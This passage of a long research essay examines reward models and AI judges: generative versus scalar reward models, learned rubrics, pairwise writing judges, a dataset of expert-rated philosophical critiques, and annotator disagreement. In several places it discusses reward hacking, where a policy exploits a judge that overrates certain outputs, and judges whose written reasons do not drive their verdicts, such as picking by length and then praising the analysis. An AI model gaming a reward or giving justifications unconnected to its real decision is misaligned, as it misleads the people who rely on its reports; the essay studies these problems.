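The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy of 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for language models prompted to act as judges, and 81.8% for generative reward models. This comparison is misleading. The first two figures are averages over several models and both languages, while the third is the English score of a single model, the best of the three that the team tested:

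| Generative reward model | English | Chinese | English, later re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% | not re-run |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

On a like-for-like basis, the three generative models averaged 64.6% over both languages. Without the best one, the average was 58.1%.

The re-run figures come from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The best model's score fell by 22 points. The other model's score barely changed, which makes a general fault in the setup less likely, but Xu and colleagues were comparing these models with one of their own, so an independent run would be useful. With the lower figure, the three generative models average about 60% in English, against 52.3% for the four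 scalar models. An advantage of 7 or 8 points is believable, but much less than the 29 points that the abstract implies.

Even the smaller advantage may have little to do with writing out reasons. In English, the best scalar model scored 62.6%, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter generative model. Among the prompted judges, OpenAI's o3 reasons at length before answering but scored 48.1% in English, below the 68.7% scored by Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not. The data may contain a mistake, because two scalar models of very different sizes have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

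Accuracy varied widely by genre. In English, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 65.5% on role-playing to 92.0% on poetry in the original results. One scalar model ranged from 21.7% on English scripts to 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Some of this variation is probably noise. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that category had only 11 pairs, so one pair would change a score by about 9 points.

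### Learning the criteria as well

A model can also write a rubric for each question and then judge by it. The checklist method described earlier prompted a fixed model to write the criteria, so they did not improve with training. Xu and colleagues built Rubric-ARM, which learns to write the criteria.

Rubric-ARM uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The first reads only the question and writes a list of criteria, marking each as a hard rule or a general principle. The second reads the question, both answers and these criteria, explains how each answer does on every criterion, and picks a winner. One RewardBench question asks whether a thumb war is violent. A competing judge preferred an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM picked the right answer, and its first criterion was that the answer must directly address thumb wars.

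Nobody labels the rubrics as good or bad. Both models train toward the same objective:

maximize the average of R, where R = 1 if the verdict matches the recorded preference, and 0 otherwise

The average covers the preference pairs, the rubrics that the first model might write and the judgements that the second might then give. By this standard, any rubric that leads the judge to the preferred answer counts as good. If people in the data tend to prefer long answers, a criterion that rewards thoroughness will do well even when the question doesn't need a thorough answer.

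The judge and the rubric writer both start by learning to imitate machine-written examples. Training then alternates between them, with the rubrics fixed while the judge trains and the judge fixed while the rubric writer trains. If both trained at once, each would have to adapt to the other's changing outputs.

Training starts with the judge because the rubric writer's training signal is noisier. If the judge is right with probability p under a given rubric, the reward has variance p(1 − p). For the rubric writer, p also varies from one rubric to the next, which adds noise. When Xu and colleagues reversed the order, average accuracy over ten sets of test pairs fell from 74.8% to 72.4%.

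Rubric-ARM scored 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for a similar system that learned only by imitation and 58.9% for Qwen3-8B when prompted to do both jobs without special training. However, half of the ten tests concern explicit instructions. On WritingPreferenceBench, which is closer to subjective work, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and the imitation-only system 60.3%.

Rubric-ARM did better when used to train policies. Xu and colleagues used it to choose between pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same policy as in the checklist experiments. One round of training raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 57.8 and its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 47.1. Learned rubrics beat the scalar model Skywork on both tests of general helpfulness, which fixed checklists had not done. Xu and colleagues took the Skywork and checklist figures from previous papers, so the setups may differ slightly.

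Not all of the underlying preferences are human. The public data behind the imitation stage include UltraFeedback, a dataset built with AI feedback.

### Training a writer with a pairwise judge

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a generative reward model to train a policy for creative writing. The reward model, which has 32 billion parameters, reads two texts, writes principles suited to the task, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10.

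The judge gets a reward of 1 if it scores the human's choice higher, −1 if it scores it lower, and 0 for a tie. When the human's choice leads by less than 2 points, the reward shrinks in proportion, so scores of 7.5 and 7.0 earn 0.25. This encourages the judge to separate the two texts clearly. For training, the team started with about 30,000 writing pairs and kept the roughly 10,000 in which a scalar reward model gave the preferred text a high score and a large lead. This filtering probably removed many labelling mistakes, but also many of the close calls that take the most judgement.

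The order of the texts also biased the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the example critiques, gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues kept a pair only if Claude's choice matched the human's in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000 pairs. In later training, they gave less weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge favoured. If it chose the first text in 60% of a batch, correct verdicts for the first text counted 0.8 times as much as usual, and those for the second 1.2 times.

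To train the policy, they had it write a group of texts for each prompt and picked one at random as a reference. The judge compared each text with the reference, and a text earned 1 if it won and −1 if it didn't. The reference improves with the policy, so the policy has to keep improving to win. The method doesn't need scores to be comparable across prompts, but a poor text can earn 1 by beating a worse one.

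Jia and colleagues report that the policy improved consistently and resisted reward hacking better than one trained with a scalar reward model. However, the training curves behind this comparison show scores from another reward model, which are weaker evidence than ratings from human readers would be.

### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

A critique can sound sensible without having influenced the verdict. Rewarding a judge for matching the human's choice doesn't prevent this because, as *R-Align* (2026) points out, that reward ignores the critique's quality. A judge that picks a memo for its length and then praises its analysis gets the same reward as one that picks it after finding a missed deadline in the other memo.

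In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges give the same reasons as people. They had GPT-5 split human explanations into separate points, then measured how many of these points appeared among a judge's five main reasons. The best of the 19 models gave only about 40% of the points. o3 and the smaller o3-mini were about equally good at picking the preferred answer, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the points than o3.

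In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human annotators rejected an answer partly because it omitted the name and exceeded 100 characters. o3-mini also rejected it, but its reasons included the other answer's emoji and a heading that described the ads as within the limit.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons match human reasons less well. The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching human reasons. This raised the share of human reasons recovered from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, was 7 points higher than with verdict-only training. This suggests learning the reasons improves the verdicts. But a judge could list all the right reasons and still base its verdict on the response's length. The share of human reasons recovered is also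 hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same reasons a second expert would mention.

A better test of what causes a verdict is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. Xu and colleagues did this by reversing the order of the answers. In one test, RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before its verdict, was right on 75.8% of the pairs with one order and 29.6% with the other. Its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of the pairs, so position clearly had a large effect, whatever reasons it wrote. Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by only about 1 point on the same test, which suggests that position had little effect on it, but other irrelevant features might still matter.

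Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activity of 41 judges while they ran. The edits could typically change a verdict starting about 58% of the way through the network's layers, while the verdict became readable at about 91%. They also found internal pathways that carry position and length biases.

In another experiment, the researchers used pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Fifty judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activity reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. So a wrong verdict doesn't always mean the model lacks the relevant information. These experiments studied verdicts, not written critiques, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the reasons are faithful. A more direct test would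 be to insert a false claim into a critique, such as that a memo missed the deadline, and see whether the verdict changes.

Some newer methods train the critique as well as the verdict. *R-Align* gives a reward only if the verdict is right and another model approves the reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (2026) checks whether the reasons are valid and support the verdict, without comparing them with an example. Either method could improve the critiques without making them more faithful, since a model might learn to write more convincing justifications. This risk is more obvious with GRAM-R², because a model that already knew the preferred answer wrote most of its example reasons.

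The safest way to use a critique of expert work is as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that a memo cites an invented case, a lawyer can look the case up, regardless of what caused the model's verdict.

### The cost of writing it out

A scalar model reads an answer once and outputs a number, while a generative model may write several paragraphs about each pair. In a speed test on 100 samples, Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds. RM-R1 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which write longer reasoning, took 171 to 382 seconds.

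Comparing answers in pairs adds to the computation. A scalar model can rank 16 drafts by scoring each once, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Motwani and colleagues suggest chess-style tournaments, in which each draft is compared with only some of the others.

Verdicts can also differ between runs, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. Taking the majority of five judgements instead of one raised Rubric-ARM's average accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%.

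### Doing without human preferences

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method behind the fiction results of Motwani and colleagues, uses no human preference data. The judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. It compares the policy's drafts in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a draft's reward for that criterion is its share of wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at about that point and then declined.

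In a test of short fiction, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the original model's 73.9% of the time. The rate fell to 55.7% when training still introduced criteria gradually but used absolute scores instead of comparisons. It was 57.5% when training used absolute scores and the whole rubric at once. This fits JudgmentBench's finding that comparisons distinguished quality better than rubric scores did.

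The 70.5% win rate with human readers came from three professional annotators, who each judged 500 pairs of stories and were unanimous on 70.8% of comparisons. They compared the trained model only with the original one, so the result doesn't show that the method beats training on human preferences, or even a simpler use of rubrics.

Motwani and colleagues also trained a model on health questions. Its score on HealthBench, a test of health advice, improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the whole-rubric method, but they report no human check of these answers. They built their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the process still relied partly on human judgement and the criteria were closely tied to the test.

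In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to improve rubrics using only synthetic answers. To test whether a criterion is necessary, their system writes good answers that violate it, edits them to comply, and compares the two versions. It favours criteria that make the answers better. A model judges which version is better, so the method depends on models that can already recognise good work. Models may not be able to do this in specialist fields. In the IntelliAsk project, for example, commercial models were poor at grading research questions.

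## A full example: scoring critiques of philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues collected expert ratings of critiques of philosophical arguments and tested how far the experts agreed. A follow-up project then trained a language model on the results to judge critiques. Each item in the dataset has a position (a text arguing for something), a critique of it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. Cooper and colleagues' paper covers 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. It is dated September 2025 but didn't appear as a preprint until July 2026.

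### Two replies to Aunt Dahlia

One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Its second premise is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports a belief, and someone could accept it while thinking that Aunt Dahlia is wrong about Bertie. Another critique objects to the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

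| Dimension | What it measures | Critique of first premise | Critique of second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00–0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
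| Dead weight | How much of it does nothing to criticize the position | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one issue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00–0.05 | 0.95–1.00 |

The experts could agree on these ratings without agreeing on whether descriptive premises can ever establish a moral conclusion. The dataset is based on the premise that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues think context makes the task easier still, because a rater who knows what a position's defenders already concede can tell whether a critique adds anything. They also think rating one dimension at a time sometimes helps.

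Aunt Dahlia is a favourable example because one of the critiques contains a plain logical error, though Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, still rated that critique 0.9 overall. The premise is weaker when a critique depends on the disputed conclusion. If a position rests on the claim that God exists and a critique simply denies it, a rater can hardly judge the critique's strength without taking a side.

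Intuition pumps, which are examples designed to draw out an intuition, raise a similar problem. The raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' own intuitions affected the ratings, and that such intuitions often correlate with views about the conclusion. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but note that other raters might have produced different results.

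### What the numbers mean

Centrality and strength together measure how much a critique should reduce a reader's confidence. Suppose a position rests on two independent reasons, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either one would be enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a fall of one-third, so a critique that attacks only that reason has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique half succeeds in refuting it, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, so a reader who had found the position convincing should become about 17% less confident.

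The product is more reliable than either number alone. If a critique shows that a voting system fails an unimportant test, one rater could call it a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on a minor claim. Four experts who rated a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, gave it strengths from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare a model's ratings with an expert's.

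Under the rubric, a critique that says only that the position doesn't justify its claims should usually get a strength of zero, as should one that only reports what most philosophers think. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique is weakest.

Adding nine bad arguments to a good one generally leaves the product unchanged but lowers correctness. The overall rating starts from the product and adjusts for insight, errors, clarity and padding, so a perfect refutation in a confused, error-filled critique might get 0.5 instead of 1.

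### Where the critiques and ratings came from

Of the positions, 168 came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Most of the rest came from philosophy coursework, language models, other datasets and the team itself. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated many critiques, had its best model judges rate them, and selected some that the judges disagreed on. It also added some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the critiques deserved it.

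Rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper, the paper's first author, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, which at ten minutes each would take about 158 hours. Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, rated 211. A judge trained on this dataset will therefore learn mostly Cooper's standard.

The dataset's other main weakness is that a critique's source is a good clue to its quality. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well by detecting these differences without understanding the arguments. Hiding the source from raters doesn't solve this, since they could often tell when a language model had written a critique.

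### Measuring a judge's errors

The obvious measure of error, the squared difference between the model's rating and the expert's, favors models that avoid extreme ratings. Suppose the expert rates every critique 0 or 1, and a model picks the right side 80% of the time. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8, even though its judgments are no more accurate. When Cooper and colleagues tried this measure, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating, which was a little over 0.3.

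They therefore use the weighted pairwise ranking error, the measure mentioned earlier that penalizes a wrongly ordered pair by the gap between the expert's ratings. It compares only critiques of the same position. Imagine a third critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument that the expert rates 0.4:

| Critique | Expert's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks second premise | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Imagined third critique | 0.4 | 0.60 |
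| Attacks first premise | 0.0 | 0.90 |

The model correctly puts the first critique in the table above both of the others, so those two pairs cost nothing. It gets the remaining pair wrong, which costs 0.4. The error for this position is the average over the three pairs:

(0 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.13

When the model gives two critiques the same rating, the penalty is half the gap between the expert's ratings. If the model had rated both of the lower critiques 0.6, the penalty for that pair would have been 0.2 and the error would have been 0.07. The paper's formula uses the model's ratings for ties, which would make the penalty for every tie zero, but its example uses the expert's. The final score averages the errors over positions, so a position with ten critiques counts the same as one with two.

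Random ratings had an error of only 0.173, because the expert ratings in most pairs are fairly close together. An error of 0.08 is therefore about half the error of guessing, and does not mean that the model got 8% of pairs wrong. A low error also does not mean that the model's ratings are about right in absolute terms. The imaginary model rated the worst critique 0.9 and was not penalized for it in the comparison with the best one. Someone who wants to discard every critique below 0.5 therefore needs a different test.

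For that purpose, Cooper and colleagues use a second measure, a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term here stands for the absolute difference between the model's rating and the expert's. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted equally, because an expert who can't understand a critique can't say much else about it.

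Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise 0.9 higher than Emery Cooper did on overall quality, 0.9 higher on the product and 1.0 higher on correctness. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Oesterheld differed from Cooper only on correctness, by 0.2, for a loss of 0.02.

### How closely the experts agreed

Most critiques were harder to agree on than that one. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, had a loss of 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other experts had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on smaller sets, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. All three experts were closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 was, but Oesterheld's average loss was still two-thirds as large as GPT-5's.

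To find out how much of this disagreement would remain after discussion, the team had four experts rate the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two more rate some of those critiques. The experts first worked without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours across two meetings, and further in writing.

The raters' average losses against the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. This comparison favours the humans somewhat, since each rater's own final ratings are part of the average.

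Rechecking the ratings may have helped more than discussing them in meetings. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, with model judgements available for comparison, and her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Discussion could have lowered it by at most about another 0.02. She thought the rechecking mattered much more than the models' judgements. If this holds for other experts, having each of them recheck their ratings would be an easy way to improve a dataset.

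Most of the large disagreements ended with every pair of raters within 0.3 of each other. They had often come from different readings of a text, or different views of how much detail a critique needs. Three large disagreements survived:

- In one case, raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another concerned an intuition pump. The position was that poverty does not reduce freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
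- The third concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters disagreed about how far the proposal already took this obvious objection into account, and gave overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70.

The second case is the hardest to reconcile with the dataset's premise, because raters' opinions of the critique depend on whether they share an intuition about freedom, which is close to the question in dispute. The third is easier to fix, because a fuller statement of the position would show whether its author had considered the objection.

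When two raters scored a critique's strength at, say, 0.4 and 0.6, they sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference, even after discussing it. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually did have a concrete reason. A reward model trained on these ratings should therefore be more reliable at separating terrible critiques from excellent ones than at ranking mediocre ones.

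### The dataset since 2025

The original paper's model scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, at 0.080, while a version of GPT-4 scored 0.152, not much better than guessing. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it (0.112 against 0.098). Cooper and colleagues guessed that this was because developers had trained models' reasoning mostly on mathematics and code.

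By August 2026 the dataset, now named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. The index combines LMCA with two other tests, giving LMCA 60% of the weight. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The best models were also well below the ceiling on LMCA itself, though the team loosely expected them to start reaching it in about a year.

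The measure has also changed. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, an LMCA score is now 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. The estimated ceiling is 85, because even an ideal judge could not predict the noise in human ratings. Unlike the ranking error, this correlation also depends on how arguments against one position compare with arguments against another. It therefore uses the ratings more fully, but it may also reward a model for recognizing the kind of text that tends to be weak.

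The dataset can also help score new arguments without further training. A model receives the rubric, a position and a few existing arguments against it with their expert ratings, and then rates a new argument against the same position. The examples show the model what kind of argument gets a 0.3 or a 0.9 for that position. Cooper and colleagues say this method gives fairly accurate ratings.

Scores from different releases are not directly comparable. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the dataset in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to check whether training models to avoid risk had damaged their reasoning about arguments. Their version had 763 critiques of 287 positions, and 747 of the critiques had complete ratings. They also had to write their own prompt for the seven dimensions, and they warn that their losses are not comparable with the published ones.

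### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes how the project used the ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The model reads a position and a critique, then rates the critique from 0 to 9 without writing any reasons.

Training the model to reason first would have required expert examples of good reasoning, which take far more effort to produce than ratings. Asking for a digit avoids the need for those examples. Before a language model writes its next word or symbol, it calculates a probability for every option, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of the ten digits and calculate the average rating. If the model gives 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 3, the average is 6.5 out of 9, or about 0.72. This result is the same every time, whereas ratings that follow written reasoning can vary.

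The untrained Qwen model ranked critiques almost as well without reasoning first. In a small preliminary test, its ranking error was 0.108 when it gave only a digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.065 and 0.050, so reasoning may help the stronger model more. However, the researchers couldn't see Opus's probabilities, so they approximated its immediate rating by averaging eight answers.

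The project trained the model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. For some of the model's large tables of weights, the adapter multiplies two much thinner tables together and adds the result as an adjustment. A full adjustment to a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns would have 25 million weights. The project used adapters of rank 16, meaning the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, so an adjustment of the same size would need only 160,000. Training fewer weights makes sense when there are only a few hundred critiques to learn from.

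The training target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating:

target for digit k ∝ e^(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve. If μ is 6 and σ is 1, the target gives about 40% to 6, 24% each to 5 and 7, and 5% each to 4 and 8. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities. The bell curve penalizes the model for matching a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale, which training on the average alone would allow.

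The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained the model with three passes through each training set. Training reduced the ranking error on the test set in all five splits. On average, it closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained judge also used much less computation than the Claude models, which both reasoned before rating and had three of their answers averaged.

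Three passes turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained for twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343 because they set some aside to monitor progress:

| Test error on one split | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer training cut the English error by 52%, compared with 31% after three passes. Repeated passes helped even on critiques the judge had not seen, although developers often train reward models for only one pass. It would be good to see the same result on the other four splits before relying on it.

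### What the judge may have learned

Much of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques, most of them written by language models. One test set included critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 29% of the model-written ones a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high.

These percentages come from 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques, so they represent about 17 and 4 critiques. The original model was also too generous, giving even the worthless human-written critiques an average score of 0.62. Learning to give lower scores could have eliminated every score above 0.9. But lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged, so it couldn't have reduced the ranking error. The judge must therefore have learned something about which critiques are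 better.

That might have been something about the arguments, or it might have been that critiques which sound like a language model are usually bad. Cooper and colleagues had warned about this shortcut, and it would produce an improvement concentrated on weak model-written critiques. How the team selected critiques could also explain the original model's errors. Some model-written critiques were in the dataset because other model judges had rated them highly, so one would expect Qwen to overrate them too. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak, and nobody had selected critiques for Qwen's errors in particular.

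To test for shortcuts, the researchers rewrote the critiques in different words. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it had not just memorized phrases from the training set. But ratings can stay steady under rewording and still be wrong. The original model's ratings also barely changed, and it gave worthless critiques 0.9. Rewording also leaves many clues in place, such as the number of points a critique makes or a habit of raising generic objections. The researchers say the judge could be using superficial cues that survive paraphrase.

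Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. The researchers suggest they stopped training too early, and the 12-pass result partly supports this. However, they ran the longer training on a split whose Mandarin error had already fallen after three passes. Nobody has yet shown that longer training would fix the two splits that got worse.

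A more direct test would be to measure the ranking error separately for model-written and human-written critiques. If training improves the judge's rankings within each group, the difference between the groups can't explain that improvement. Experts who took no part in the original ratings could also rate a new set of critiques. The judge learned mainly from Emery Cooper, so a low error might partly reflect how well it predicts her views, including on intuition pumps where other experts rate differently.

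The researchers had also not yet trained a policy to write critiques that score well with this judge. They see this as the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The test critiques came from the same sources as the training critiques, but a policy would produce new kinds of critique during training, which would reinforce any that the judge overrated.

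## What the score means when experts disagree

The judge of philosophical critiques had a fairly clear target, because one person supplied nearly all of its ratings. Most projects ask several people to rate each answer. When the raters disagree, developers usually take a majority vote or pool all the judgements, which makes sense if the dissenters were mistaken, but often they weren't.

### Carelessness, readings and standards

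Suppose three lawyers compare two memos about resisting a subpoena, and one disagrees with the other two. She may have been careless and missed that her preferred memo gets the deadline wrong. She may have read the task differently, looking for advice to the client while her colleagues looked for arguments to put to a judge. Or she may have a different standard and think one strong objection matters more than thorough coverage.

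Only careless errors are noise, and they tend to cancel out as more lawyers vote. When lawyers read the task differently or have different standards, extra votes only show how many favor each reading or standard.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) count disagreement caused by unclear instructions as noise, because researchers can rewrite the instructions. That is good advice before data collection. Once the votes are in, however, they answer two different questions, and averaging them can't recover the answer to either.

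Kraus and Kroll also warn against defining a task so tightly that people have to agree. They cite a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by violence. Its raters agreed with one another, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Carelessness seems to explain only some of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disputed pairs from two datasets of general chatbot requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The most common cause was a difference in taste about length, which played a part in 38% of the disputes in one dataset and 44% in the other. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20% and 22%. For example, when a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the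 first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The proportions could be quite different for legal memos or philosophical critiques. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Annotators who apply different standards can also look careless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators had highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels, their highlights overlapped substantially, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. They had noticed the same evidence but judged it by different standards.

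The simplest way to find out why experts disagree is to have them review their judgments and then discuss them. An expert who was careless will usually correct herself, and discussion will reveal where the experts read the text differently, as it did for most of the large disagreements about philosophical critiques. Any disagreement that remains is probably due to different standards.

### Is 71.4% agreement a ceiling?

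The example of the summary labelers showed that the highest accuracy a model could reach may be above the rate at which experts agree.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, nevertheless treat agreement between experts as the limit for long research reports written by AI systems. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each pair, and used the majority vote as the label. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

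The team then trained a model to write a rubric for each question and used a second model to mark the reports against it. This method matched the majority's choice on 65.68% of test pairs. GPT-5 matched it on 59.93% when asked directly which report was better, and a general rubric written by people matched it on 48.78%, slightly worse than guessing. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

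The 71.4% bound is how often one expert matches another, but the model's target was the majority of three experts. The majority is easier to predict because it averages out some individual variation. How much easier depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

Suppose first that every pair divides experts equally, with each expert picking the more popular report with probability 0.827. Two experts will then agree 71.4% of the time:

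0.827² + 0.173² = 0.714

A perfect predictor always names the more popular report. It is right whenever at least two of the three experts pick that report:

0.827³ + 3 × 0.827² × 0.173 = 0.92

Now suppose that all experts agree on 42.8% of pairs and each expert tosses a coin on the rest. Two experts still agree 71.4% of the time (0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5), but because nobody can predict a coin toss, even the best possible predictor matches an expert only 71.4% of the time.

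| | Every pair equally divisive | Some pairs unanimous, the rest coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three experts all agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| A fourth expert matches the majority of three | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| A perfect predictor matches the majority of three | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Four experts split two against two | 12.3% | 21.5% |

These are the two extremes, so the true ceiling is somewhere between 71.4% and 92%. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the lowest value the ceiling could have, as the upper bound. The model has covered 73% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling if the ceiling is 71.4%, but only 37% if it is 92%.

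Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. This doesn't help to locate the ceiling, because both scenarios would produce almost exactly that rate. A fourth judgement on each pair would help, because the scenarios would produce different numbers of even splits. A few hundred pairs would probably be enough to tell the extremes apart.

The claim that ambiguity explains most of the remaining error looks doubtful even without more data. Suppose the rubrics did no better than chance on the 42.2% of pairs where the experts split two to one. To reach 65.68% overall, they must have been right on about 77% of the unanimous pairs:

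0.578 × 0.77 + 0.422 × 0.5 = 0.656

They therefore got about 23% of the unanimous pairs wrong, or more if they beat chance on the split ones. Three experts can agree by luck, but even in the coin-toss scenario, that would make a perfect predictor wrong on at most 12.5% of unanimous pairs. So a good part of the error seems to come from the model. This assumes that the test pairs were about as divisive as the whole dataset. Lv and colleagues could test this by publishing accuracy separately for unanimous and split pairs.

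The 71.4% is also specific to this set of reports. The team kept the two best reports for each question because a model learns less from pairs with an obvious winner. Experts would presumably agree more often about a random pair, so the ceiling would be higher.

### What pooling does to a divided panel

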